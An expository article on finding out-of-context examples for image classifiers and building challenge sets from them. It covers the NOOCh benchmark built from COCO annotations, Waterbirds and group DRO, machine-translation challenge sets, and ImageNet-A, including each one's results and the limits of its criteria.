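# Automatic discovery of out-of-context examples and generation of challenge sets for machine learning models

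## What out-of-context examples are and how a test set can isolate them

An out-of-context example is an input in which the thing a machine learning model has to recognise appears without its usual surroundings, or the usual surroundings appear without the thing. For a model that decides whether a photograph contains a cow, a cow standing on pavement is out of context, and so is a green field with no cow in it. People can easily classify both photographs, but the model may well get both wrong because most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass.

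Context here means everything in an input, other than the thing the model must recognise, that helps to predict the answer. In the terms of *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021), the cow on pavement is a hard positive because the target is present although the context suggests that it is absent. The empty field is a hard negative because the target is absent although the context suggests that it is present. A model that answers "cow" more readily will get more hard positives right and more hard negatives wrong. On a test set with only one kind, a model can therefore score higher just by changing how readily it answers "cow".

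*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this failure with three photographs of cows, labelled by the commercial service ClarifAI. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

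Three pictures are weak evidence, but the same researchers also measured the effect with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one place. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those locations and on photographs from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the old locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice the rate at old ones. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so it probably does not explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from things that a crop leaves in, such as lighting and camera angle.

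### Why training by average loss favours context

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answer to one example is. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer: about 0.01 if that probability was 99%, about 4.6 if it was 1%. Standard training looks for the model f that makes the mean of these numbers over the n training examples as small as possible:

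(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the loss. Every example carries the same weight, so a group of examples matters in proportion to its size. If 95 cows in 100 stand on grass, a change that makes the model lean on grass lowers the loss on 95 pictures and raises it on 5. Unless those 5 get very much worse, the mean goes down and the change stays. The formula contains nothing that would mark the cow as a better reason for the answer than the grass.

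Accuracy on an ordinary test set is also an average, so it too can hide poor performance on out-of-context examples. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95% of the cases are in context and a model gets 98% of them right, while 5% are out of context and it gets 40% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. A second model that gets 95% right in both groups would score slightly lower, at 95.0%.

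*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that exposes the effect. Its images show birds cut out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images the bird is on the matching background, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of them. The smallest of the four groups formed by bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that there are enough of the rare cases to measure. The averages reported in the paper weight the four groups by their training proportions.

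A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group when it was trained until it fitted every training image. It had fitted even the rare training images, but what it learned from them carried over poorly to new ones. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, close to what a classifier that uses only the background would get. In that run the model could not fit all the training images, and minimising the average loss sacrificed accuracy on the small group.

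Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the mean. After the same single pass, it reached 86.0% on the worst group and 93.2% on average. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% and 93.5%, respectively, for group DRO in a comparison of methods. However, group DRO needs a group label on every training image, so someone must already suspect that the background is a problem.

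Methods that score high on Waterbirds can also do much worse when the mix of species within the rare groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this shift. One method, PDE, did slightly better than the paper's own on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% under the shift.

Out-of-context examples also occur in text. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions in the training data, so a sentence that contains "never" but follows from the other is out of context, much like the cow on pavement. On this task, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 82.5%, but only 65.7% on the combination of answer and negation where the model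 did worst.

### Neighbouring problems

Out-of-context examples are rare but possible in the training distribution, the range of inputs from which the training data came. A large enough collection of farm photographs would eventually include a cow on pavement. An out-of-distribution input, such as a chest X-ray given to a cow detector, comes from a different domain. Declining to answer may be sensible for the X-ray, but the cow photograph has a right answer, which the model should give. Madras and Zemel make this distinction, though some of the datasets they discuss don't fit it neatly.

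An adversarially perturbed input is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too faintly for a person to see, so that a particular model errs. The object's surroundings stay the same. An out-of-context example, such as a cow on a road, shows an object in unusual surroundings and can occur without an attacker.

"Out-of-context reasoning" in language models is a different subject. There, "context" means the prompt, and the phrase refers to a model using facts from its training that are not in the prompt.

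### From a suspicion to a test set

Researchers who want to measure how models fail on out-of-context examples first have to decide which examples count. Their criteria have included the background, the other objects in the scene, the camera, and the year. Madras and Zemel's framework lets researchers choose the criterion but requires them to state it explicitly.

1. Choose some auxiliary information C, that is, data about each example beyond its input and label, such as object outlines, captions or time stamps.
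2. Choose a notion of "out of context" and turn it into an OOC criterion φ, a yes-or-no rule that gives 1 if an example counts as out of context and 0 if it does not.
3. Restrict the test set to the examples with φ = 1. Optionally, also restrict the training set to those with φ = 0.

They then show that existing benchmarks fit the scheme, including Waterbirds, iWildCam and FMoW. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) adapted iWildCam from wildlife monitoring and FMoW from satellite imaging.

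| Dataset | Task | Auxiliary information C | φ = 1 when | Share of training set with φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background, water or land | the background does not match the bird | 5% |
| iWildCam | animal species in a camera-trap photograph | identity of the camera | the camera is not a training camera | none |
| FMoW | building or land use in a satellite image | date of the image | the image is later than the training period | none |

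The two papers report slightly different splits. Madras and Zemel give 245 training cameras for iWildCam and put the FMoW boundary at 2013. Koh and colleagues count 243 cameras. Their FMoW training images end before 2013, but they use images from 2013 to 2015 for validation and test on those from 2016 and later.

A more serious difference is in which images φ selects. In Waterbirds, φ compares C with the correct answer and selects only images whose background suggests the wrong one. The rules for iWildCam and FMoW don't use the correct answer. They select unfamiliar images, which need not be misleading. For example, a deer photographed by a new camera may be standing in a typical wood. Since no photograph from the test cameras occurs in training, the setting is also closer to out-of-distribution testing. Koh and colleagues classify iWildCam as "domain generalization", their term for testing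 on domains absent from training, and FMoW as a mixture of that and a change in the proportions of known groups. The framework accommodates all of these, but "out-of-context performance" is a different quantity for each φ.

C can come from another model's loss instead of from human annotators, as in test sets that consist of the images a model gets wrong. It can also come from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. An unusual picture of a cow then lies far from the typical ones. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, embeds images and texts in one space, so it can be used to compute how well a photograph matches a phrase like "a cow on a beach" even if nobody has labelled the photograph.

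### Scoring a restricted test set

Even after φ has picked the examples, the choice of metric can hide a drop in performance. Precision is the share of a model's "cow" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cows that it finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues use macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all species, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 at known cameras to 31.0 at new ones, while average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy gives most of the weight to common cases, such as the roughly one third of images that show no animal.

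Madras and Zemel use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly drawn positive example higher than a randomly drawn negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Between 1% and 10% of the examples in their tasks are positive, so a model that labeled every example negative would have an accuracy of at least 90% but an AUC of 0.5. On a set containing only hard positives and hard negatives, AUC can fall below 0.5. For example, a cow detector that scores pictures by the amount of grass in them would rank empty fields above cows on pavement.

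A low score on the restricted set still does not prove that context caused it. The selected examples could be harder for other reasons, such as smaller objects or less accurate labels. Waterbirds deals with this by controlling which bird goes on which background. For natural data, Koh and colleagues describe a check that they ran on tissue slides from five hospitals. A model trained on three hospitals recognised tumours in slides from a fifth with 71.0% accuracy. When they moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the remaining nine rose to 82.9%. The slides were the same, so much of the original shortfall came from their unfamiliarity. They did not run this comparison for iWildCam, but say it would be worth doing.

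A shift in the data does not always make a model fail. Koh and colleagues also list datasets that they left out because the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and review sentiment across product categories. A reasonable person would have suspected both shifts of causing a drop, so a test was needed to rule it out.

### Where challenge sets come from

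A test set selected or built to measure one suspected weakness is called a challenge set. The name comes from language processing, but computer vision had a small hand-picked precursor. In the early 2010s, Choi et al., in *A Tree-Based Context Model for Object Recognition*, used 26 photographs of objects in the wrong place, at the wrong scale or in the wrong scene to test whether a program could find the object that did not belong. Their program compared how likely each object was given the related objects in the scene with how likely it was on its own, and picked the one that the scene made least likely. When people supplied the correct labels for every object, the program's first choice was right in 19 of the 26 images. When it relied on an object detector, an out-of-context object was among its first two choices in only 10.

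Out-of-context objects are hard to find automatically because objects in odd settings also tend to look odd, so detectors miss them. An unexpected detection may be a real object out of context or a mistake. In *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, Choi, Torralba and Willsky enlarged the collection to 209 images and worked from a psychologist's list of what makes a scene look wrong: objects without support, improbable objects, unusual positions, and unusual sizes.

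*A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) presents 108 English sentences, each written to test one point where French grammar differs from English. One begins "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us". The French verb has to agree with the plural "calls", although the singular "mother" is right next to it. Three French speakers judged, yes or no, whether the system had correctly translated the point each sentence was testing. With two exceptions, the sentences use only words that occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so that rare vocabulary would not affect the result.

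The systems' scores on the challenge set had little relation to their scores on BLEU, the standard automatic measure, which compares a translation with a reference by the words they share. The better of two older systems led the other by 2.3 BLEU points but by only 1 percentage point on the challenge set. A neural system led the better of those two by only 0.4 BLEU points but by 21 percentage points on the challenge set. The challenge set was not meant to replace random test sets, which are still needed to predict how a system will do on new text.

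Writing such sentences takes an expert in both languages. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) points out that a set for English to French is of limited use for French to English, and that one would ideally construct challenge sets automatically. Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, still need experts, who make small edits to existing test items, typically just enough to change the right answer.

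Madras and Zemel name both traditions as inspirations for NOOCh, their suite of challenge sets extracted from an annotated image collection. They suggest that discovering out-of-context examples automatically would let people generate and explore hypotheses faster about which context shifts models struggle with, possibly in the way that automatic test generation helps in debugging software. A test generator produces inputs that a programmer would not have thought of or had the patience to write. A program with four settings of three values each has 81 configurations, but nine well-chosen tests cover every pair of values from different settings. If the tests that fail all share one pair, that pair is a good place to start looking for the bug.

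The analogy with software is imperfect. Software has a finite list of settings, but nobody has a list of everything that might serve as context for a cow. A crash is obvious, but a generated picture needs an oracle (a person, rule or model) to decide the correct answer. A programmer can also confirm a guess by changing a line and rerunning the test, and neural networks have no close equivalent. Madras and Zemel present the idea as a hope. Their experiments compare training methods on the new test sets, and do not measure how quickly people form hypotheses or whether those hypotheses are right. Madras and Zemel also expect that computation will always miss some out-of-context examples, because such examples are exceptions to rules, and that a person will have to look at the data to find them.

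## NOOCh: finding out-of-context images through annotations

Madras and Zemel built NOOCh, short for Naturally-Occurring Out-of-context Challenge sets, from an existing collection of unedited photographs whose contents people had outlined and described. They wrote two rules that use these annotations to determine whether a picture is out of context for a given object. Each rule is one choice of φ, the yes-or-no function in their framework. Both rules run on the same pictures, so the results also show how much measured "out-of-context performance" depends on how the designer defines context.

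### What the annotations contain

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Annotators wrote five captions for each picture and outlined the "things" in it, meaning objects with a definite size and shape, such as cars and cows. They did not outline grass, sky or road, which a model is quite likely to use as context. *COCO-Stuff* labels every pixel of 120,000 COCO pictures, adding 91 classes of "stuff", or background material without a fixed extent. Madras and Zemel count 81 thing classes and 90 stuff classes instead of the usual 80 and 91, but the total is 171 either way.

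Each class gives a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cow or whether it contains grass. The labels of COCO's official test set are not public, so Madras and Zemel pooled the pictures whose labels were public and split them again, into 86,302 for training, 12,328 for validation and 24,657 for testing. The classifier gets only the pixels as input. Madras and Zemel used the outlines and captions to sort the test pictures and, for some training methods, to divide the training pictures into groups.

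### Context as a large object that often comes along

The co-occurrence/extractibility (CE) criterion treats other objects as the context. To be a useful shortcut to an object Y, an object C should often appear with Y and be easier to detect ("more extractible") than Y. If C were harder to detect, a model would do better to look for Y directly. COCO has no annotation for ease of detection, so Madras and Zemel use size instead, because larger objects tend to be easier to find.

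Let Area(C) be the share of the picture that all instances of C cover together, or 0 if there are none. The strength of C as a cue for Y is then

A(C, Y) = E[ Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y = 1 ]

where E stands for the mean and the condition Y = 1 restricts it to training pictures that contain Y. C counts as a context cue for Y if A(C, Y) is greater than a threshold α. Madras and Zemel set α to 0.05, so a cue has to cover, on average, over 5 percentage points more of the picture than the object does.

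Here is the calculation for four training pictures with cows. The areas are invented.

| Picture | Cow | Grass | Road | Grass − cow | Road − cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| herd in a meadow | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| two cows at a fence | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| cow beside a lane | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| cow in a village street | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
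| Mean | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.125 |

A(grass, cow) is 0.10, so grass is a cue for cows. A(road, cow) is −0.125, so road is not.

Another threshold, β, sets how much of a test picture a cue must cover to count. A picture with a cow is a hard positive if every cue for cows covers less than β of it. A picture without a cow is a hard negative if at least one cue covers more than β. With β = 0.1, a cow on pavement with 3% grass is a hard positive, and an empty field with 70% grass is a hard negative. A cow in a picture that is half grass is an easy positive, and a street with no cow and 2% grass is an easy negative.

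The rule is asymmetric when an object has several cues. For surfboards, the cues are sea and sky. A picture with a surfboard is a hard positive only if it has little of both, while a picture without one is a hard negative if it has a lot of either. The asymmetry comes from assuming that any one cue is evidence for the object and that only the absence of all of them is evidence against it. The test set has 147 hard positives and 4,011 hard negatives for surfboards.

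Madras and Zemel print β = 1 in the main text, but they must mean 0.1, the value used in a figure caption and the supplement. No cue can cover more than the whole picture, so with β = 1 there would be no hard negatives, and practically every picture with a cow would be a hard positive. But they report 2,360 hard negatives for cows, and 194 hard positives among the 445 pictures with a cow.

About 70 of the 171 classes have at least one cue at α = 0.05. The pairs include car and road, bowl and dining table, and cow and grass, while traffic lights have four cues: buildings, road, sky and trees. These pairs are intuitive, which Madras and Zemel take as some evidence that the method works. It is also a reason to doubt that the method will suggest many context shifts a person would not have thought of. But the method does save the labour of going through 171 classes and finding the pictures for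 each.

### Context as the overall scene

The gist criterion uses the captions instead of the outlines. A person who glances at a photograph knows at once that it shows a birthday party or a harbour, and Madras and Zemel assume that five captions capture this "gist". They put each caption through SBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into an embedding, and average the five results into one vector e for the picture. They also average the vectors of all training pictures that contain a cow, which gives a vector m for the typical cow scene. The comparison is the cosine similarity

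cos(e, m) = (e · m) / (‖e‖ ‖m‖)

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A picture with a cow is a hard positive if its similarity to m is below a threshold τ. A picture without a cow is a hard negative if its similarity is above τ. The pictures without cows get no average of their own, because their captions may have little in common.

The formula has one τ, but Madras and Zemel set it separately for positives and negatives in each task so that both criteria would select equally many pictures. For cars, both thresholds came out at 0.48. For cows they are 0.73 for positives and 0.24 for negatives, and for airplanes 0.81 and 0.19. A picture with a similarity of 0.5 to the typical cow scene is therefore hard whether or not it contains a cow. If it does, it counts as an unusual place for a cow, and if it doesn't, as a place where one would expect a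 cow. Many of the gist hard negatives have a context that only faintly suggests the object.

Two pictures in the paper show that the CE and gist criteria can give opposite results. In one, cows stand on pavement. The CE criterion selects it as a hard positive because there is no grass, but the gist criterion does not select it, because cows are the main subject. The other shows a giraffe with several white cows on a grassy field behind it. There is plenty of grass, so the CE criterion treats it as easy, but the gist criterion selects it as a hard positive because the giraffe is the focus.

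The two judgements concern different things, and I would not call either simply wrong. The cows behind the giraffe are standing where cows usually stand, but the picture as a whole is unusual, as is the small part that cows play in it. The other published examples differ in a similar way. For airplanes, the CE criterion selects the inside of a cabin because no sky is visible, while the gist criterion selects an odd scene with visible sky. For bowls, a dinner table with many plates and no bowl is a CE hard negative, and a paper plate on a desk is a gist hard negative.

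### How twelve tasks became 24 challenge sets

Madras and Zemel trained a classifier for each of the 171 classes the standard way, by minimising average loss. In nearly all of the tasks, under both criteria, hard positives had a higher average loss than positives overall, and hard negatives had a higher average loss than negatives overall. The criteria therefore tend to find more difficult images across a wide range of objects.

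They then kept the 12 tasks with the largest gap between average loss on CE hard examples and average loss on all examples. They required at least 50 hard positives and 50 hard negatives per task, and dropped sheep, handbags, bottles and wine glasses as too similar to tasks with a larger gap. That left cars, bowls, boats, fire hydrants, airplanes, cows, backpacks, cups, surfboards, ties, sports balls and kites. Using two criteria for each task gives 24 challenge sets, 12 in NOOCh-CE and 12 in NOOCh-Gist.

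Choosing the 12 tasks with the largest gaps is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but it inflates the typical gap. Their average is a poor guide to the other 159 tasks. Part of any measured gap is also due to chance, and this selection favours tasks where chance made the gap larger. The proportion of positives may also inflate the gap. About 10% of all test pictures contain a car, but 62% of the CE hard examples for cars do, and positives have a much higher loss than negatives under standard training. If the average pools positives and negatives, a hard set with many positives will have a higher loss even where context makes no difference.

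### The nine training methods

All nine methods train the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They differ in how much weight they give each training picture.

Standard training gives every picture the same weight. Two methods correct for positive labels being rare. Label reweighting multiplies the loss on each picture by (1/w)^a, where w is the share of training pictures with the same label and a controls the strength of the correction. If 2% of pictures contain a cow and a = 1, each picture with a cow gets a weight of 50 and each picture without one gets a weight of about 1. Label undersampling samples pictures in proportion to these weights instead of multiplying the loss.

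Four methods use groups, which the paper calls environments. Following Sagawa and colleagues, Madras and Zemel form four for each task by crossing the object with its strongest cue: cows with grass, cows without grass, grass without cows, and neither. Environment reweighting and environment undersampling work like the label versions, with w as the share of the picture's group. Group DRO minimises

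max over c of { ℓ_c(f) + K/√n_c }

Here ℓ_c(f) is the average loss of model f on group c, n_c is the number of pictures in that group, and K is a setting. The term K/√n_c does not depend on the model, so it can only change which group counts as the worst. With K = 30, a group of 900 pictures gets an extra 1.0 and a group of 90,000 gets 0.1. Training then concentrates on the small group until its average loss is 0.9 below that of the large one. The extra term is there because small groups are easy to memorise, so their training loss understates the model's loss on new examples.

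Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims for a representation on which the same classifier is the best for every group. It minimises the sum of the groups' losses plus a penalty. To compute the penalty, IRM multiplies the model's output by a number w and measures the slope of each group's loss at w = 1. If the slope is not zero, changing w would lower that group's loss, so the classifier is not the best one for that group. The penalty grows with the size of the slope.

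The last two methods use no group information. CVaR (conditional value at risk) averages the loss over only the 5% to 15% of examples with the highest loss in these experiments. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 1, an example with q = 0.9 keeps a tenth of its loss and one with q = 0.2 keeps four fifths.

Each method except standard training has a setting to tune. Madras and Zemel chose the value that minimised the larger of the losses on hard positives and hard negatives in the validation set. So the methods "without" group information did use the out-of-context labels, but only for tuning. A developer who doesn't know which context matters could not tune them that way.

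### Results on hard examples

The table gives the AUC on hard examples only. The NOOCh figures are averages over the 12 tasks, and the hard examples in Waterbirds are the birds on the wrong background.

| Method | Extra information in the training loss | NOOCh-CE | NOOCh-Gist | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.691 |
| CVaR | none | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.703 |
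| Focal loss | none | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.506 |
| Label reweighting | share of each answer | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.657 |
| Label undersampling | share of each answer | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.701 |
| Environment reweighting | groups | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.744 |
| Environment undersampling | groups | 0.888 | 0.847 | 0.778 |
| Group DRO | groups | 0.911 | 0.849 | 0.929 |
| IRM | groups | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.788 |

On the CE hard examples, standard training does much better than a model that relied on context alone. In the cow task, for example, the only context cue is grass. By construction, all hard positives have less than 10% grass and all hard negatives have more, so a model that scored each picture by its area of grass would have an AUC of 0. Standard training reaches 0.935. The network mostly recognizes the cow itself, though context causes some errors.

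Group DRO raises the average AUC by 0.046 on NOOCh-CE, by 0.023 on NOOCh-Gist and by 0.238 on Waterbirds. Standard training leaves more room for improvement on Waterbirds, but the gain there is also larger as a share of that room. Group DRO closes 77% of the gap to a perfect score on Waterbirds, compared with 34% on NOOCh-CE and 13% on NOOCh-Gist.

The source of the groups is a better explanation. On Waterbirds, the groups are exactly the combinations of bird and background that define the hard examples. On NOOCh-CE, they come from the same outlines as the criterion but use only the strongest cue, so they match the definition of "hard" less closely. On NOOCh-Gist, captions define the hard examples, while the groups are still based on outlines. Group DRO gains more when the groups are closer to φ, so its result on NOOCh-CE partly tests whether a model can learn to handle a shift that its trainer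 has already specified. NOOCh-Gist is the better guide for a context shift that nobody has labelled, and group DRO's benefit there is small.

Madras and Zemel conclude that semi-synthetic datasets such as Waterbirds may overestimate what these methods can do, and that access to group information matters more than the algorithm that uses it. On both NOOCh suites, simple reweighting by environment comes within 0.006 of group DRO, while on Waterbirds group DRO is 0.14 ahead of every other method. I find the second conclusion well supported for these 12 tasks. The overestimate may come less from the artificial images in Waterbirds than from its simple pattern of one background per kind of bird. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of 152,064 generated images, includes sets that pair groups of classes with groups of backgrounds. On its hardest versions, the methods then current stayed below 70% accuracy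 with a ResNet-50, so an artificial dataset does not necessarily make methods look better than they are.

The results also vary by task. Group DRO raises the AUC on CE hard examples from 0.769 to 0.891 for cars but lowers it from 0.870 to 0.825 for cups. On NOOCh-Gist, it does worse than standard training for fire hydrants and surfboards. Although the gist sets are harder on average, ties and kites are easier for the standard model under the gist criterion than under the CE criterion. Across repeated training runs, the averages had standard deviations of at most 0.004. These deviations reflect chance in training but not in which pictures ended up in the sets, which may matter for small sets such as the kite task's 55 hard positives.

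### What the gains cost

Methods that did better on hard examples tended to do worse on easy ones. Under the CE criterion, standard training had an average AUC of 0.984 on easy examples, compared with 0.952 for group DRO. In easy examples the context matches the label, as with a cow on grass or an empty street without grass, so a model that has learned to ignore the grass loses useful evidence.

There is also a trade-off between hard positives and hard negatives. Averaged over the tasks, standard training missed 49.5% of the CE hard positives and gave a wrong "yes" on 3.2% of the hard negatives, while group DRO missed 20.1% and was wrong on 13.6%. Much of that change comes from predicting "yes" more readily. The effect is clearest with focal loss, which missed 20.0% of hard positives, about the same as group DRO, but was wrong on 28.5% of hard negatives. Its AUC was lower than that of standard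 training, so it was no better at telling the two apart.

On the tie task, Group DRO cut the share of missed hard positives from 83% to 38%, or about 60 fewer pictures. But wrong answers over the whole test set rose from roughly 400 to roughly 3,100, nearly all of them ties that were not there. The AUC on hard examples also rose, from 0.742 to 0.806, so a stricter cut-off for "yes" could probably undo much of the increase in errors. A reader who saw only the AUC or only the error on hard positives would miss that increase and not know that the cut-off needed changing.

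Calibration followed a different pattern. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Standard training and undersampling had the best calibration on both hard and easy examples, so the group-based methods had no advantage even on the hard ones. Madras and Zemel suggest that work on calibration might avoid some of the tradeoff between average and out-of-context performance, but they did not test this.

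Individual pictures help to explain the errors. Among the CE hard examples for cars, group DRO improved most over standard training on a toy car on a living-room shelf and an ordinary empty street, both cases it should help with. It did worst, relative to standard training, on a picture with a road-like pavement and a car far off in one corner, where it leaned towards "no car", and on a snowy scene with a stop sign and some dark objects, where it leaned towards "car". Madras and Zemel hypothesize that the training had rewarded "no" on road-like backgrounds and "yes" where there was no road. If so, the model still relied on context, but in the opposite direction. The same effect may explain the two cow pictures, where group DRO and IRM did better than standard training on the cows on pavement and worse on the cows in the field behind the giraffe. These are explanations after the fact for a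 handful of photographs, and the paper lacks the obvious check of replacing the background and running the model again.

### Where the criteria go wrong

Madras and Zemel define out-of-context examples as uncommon, but many pictures that count as out of context under the CE criterion are not unusual. Of the 2,585 test pictures with a car, 1,539 (60%) are hard positives, and the share over all 12 tasks is 44%. Because A is a mean of areas, a minority of pictures with a lot of road can raise it above α even if most cars appear with little road in view. The gist criterion has the same shares because Madras and Zemel matched its numbers to those of the CE criterion.

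A also does not account for pictures without the object. Suppose that walls cover 20% of the average picture, whether or not there is a clock in it, and that clocks cover 2%. Then A(wall, clock) is 0.18, far above the threshold, although a wall does not help to predict a clock. A measure of how well context predicts an object would have to compare pictures with and without that object. The kite task may have this problem. Its hard negatives make up 28% of all test pictures without a kite, and the standard model wrongly predicted a kite in just 0.4% of them, whereas it missed the kite in 39% of the hard positives.

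Area is a rough proxy for how easy something is to detect. A stop sign is small but designed to be noticed, and a large stretch of dim wall may be hard to identify. Since a cue must be larger than the object on average, a computer mouse can never count as a cue for a keyboard, however often the two appear together.

Close-ups are a related problem. If a cow fills 95% of the frame, grass can cover at most 5%, so the picture becomes a hard positive wherever the cow is standing, even though it may be very easy to classify. The airplane cabin is more difficult because an airplane looks very different from the inside than from the outside. The toy car may be hard because it is tiny. Madras and Zemel do not match hard and easy pictures for object size or viewpoint, so the drop in AUC combines the effects of context, size and viewpoint. Comparing pictures whose objects are similar in size would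 partly separate these effects, and the object outlines needed to do this already exist.

Both criteria depend on what annotators chose to record. COCO-Stuff has no classes for lighting, season, camera angle or image quality, so the CE criterion cannot find shifts in them. Captions might mention some of these, but people write about what strikes them and may well leave out the cows behind a giraffe. Labels can also be wrong. When Madras and Zemel searched for the hard examples with the highest loss, they found a "hard negative" in the tie task that did contain a tie. They report few such mistakes, but in a set of 55 hard positives even one shifts the error by almost 2 percentage points.

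Madras and Zemel caution that computation will miss some exceptions. They say they chose yes-or-no tasks because these are simple to analyse. Most applications require choosing among many classes or outlining objects. They also warn that AUC may not be the most relevant measure for a given application.

### Similar tests on newer models

All the NOOCh results come from one type of network in 2021, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, could behave differently. *SpurLens* (2025) provides some evidence about these models, also using COCO images. It finds misleading cues with object detectors instead of human outlines, which avoids annotation but introduces the detectors' errors. OWLv2 proposes few objects, and Grounding DINO produces many false alarms.

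One experiment prompted the model Qwen2-VL to describe each image in detail, without asking about a particular object. The descriptions mentioned an absent target object in 8.8% of cases on pictures with strong cues for it, and in 1.4% on pictures with weak cues. Pictures with strong cues but no target object are effectively hard negatives, and the result suggests that the problem seen in classifiers persists in models that write free text. It does not show whether NOOCh's own sets would still be difficult, because the cues, the pictures and the measure all differ. ORIC, a later method that also draws on COCO, uses a language model to identify which objects one would expect in a scene.

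## ImageNet-A: selecting the images a model gets wrong

Unlike NOOCh, which depends on people having outlined or captioned the contents of every picture, adversarial filtration needs no annotation of context. Researchers collect many real images, keep those that a chosen reference model gets wrong, and remove unsuitable ones by hand. In Madras and Zemel's framework, the auxiliary information C is the reference model's answer, and φ = 1 if that answer is wrong. Researchers don't have to guess which surroundings might mislead a model. But filtering doesn't show why the model failed, and context is only one of many possible reasons.

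Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs. Unlike adversarially perturbed inputs, the photographs are unmodified.

### How the filter works

Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's standard task so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, such as labeling a Persian cat as a candle. They avoided classes that often form the background of a picture, such as valleys, and classes that tend to overlap, such as sinks and medicine cabinets. These exclusions keep the correct answers unambiguous, but they remove some pairs of objects where one is strong context for the other.

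They then went through four steps:

1. Download images that users had labelled or tagged with one of the classes, from sources such as the nature website iNaturalist and the photo site Flickr.
2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each image. Delete the image if the networks get any crop right, or if either gives the correct class a confidence above 15%.
3. Keep at most 15 images of each confusion, such as Persian cats taken for lynxes.
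4. Pick out by hand the clear images that show only one of the classes.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 images. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then reviewed the remaining images and chose 80. The work took several months. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students' accuracy on the finished set is about 90%.

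The networks removed about 89% of the dragonfly images, and the final 80 are less than 1% of the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more with more time, so the size of ImageNet-A doesn't indicate how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs. The limit of 15 adds variety but hides how common each confusion was, which could have been a clue to a systematic cause.

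### Scores then and now

On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, typical classifiers were right at least 90% of the time. On ImageNet-A, the older network AlexNet scored 1.77%, DenseNet-121 scored 2.16% and a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. The best network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, DeiT-base, reached 28.2%. They had selected the images using two other networks, so the images were also hard for networks not used in the selection.

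Changes to training helped little. A ResNet-50 reached 7.3% accuracy with the best method of altering the training images, and 11.41% with pretraining on about 14 million labelled images. Further training on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the remaining 20% below 2%. Accuracy would probably have improved somewhat if one misleading cue had caused most of the errors, but 80% of the set is only about 30 images per class, so this is weak evidence against a single cue.

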